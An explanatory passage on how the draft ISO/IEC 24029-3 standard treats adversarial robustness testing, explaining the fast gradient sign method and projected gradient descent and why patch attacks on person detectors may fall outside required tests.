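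The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which the Greek standards body has posted for comment, is an international text, but it gives an idea of what a robustness standard might ask about attacks. For tests with a fixed maximum perturbation, ISO/IEC suggest attacks such as the fast gradient sign method:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

Here *L* measures the network's error, and its gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which changing each colour value increases that error. The method moves every value by *ε* in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent, another method in the draft, takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted range after each one, so it usually finds stronger attacks.

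In their usual form, both methods change the whole image slightly, so they don't test for patches. But the draft doesn't specify how to measure the maximum perturbation. A developer could define it as any change to 5 percent of the pixels, and the test would then include patches. The draft doesn't require this, because it states only that developers "can" measure adversarial robustness in this way.

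The draft's general rules can cover deliberate attack more strictly. Developers "shall" identify, document and evaluate the risks to robustness that can occur in use, and must set and justify thresholds for their tests. If the maker of the warehouse robot lists patched clothing as a risk, an assessor can ask for a patch test and a limit on missed detections. If the maker leaves it out, the assessor has to argue that the list is incomplete, and the published attacks on person detectors would be good evidence for that.
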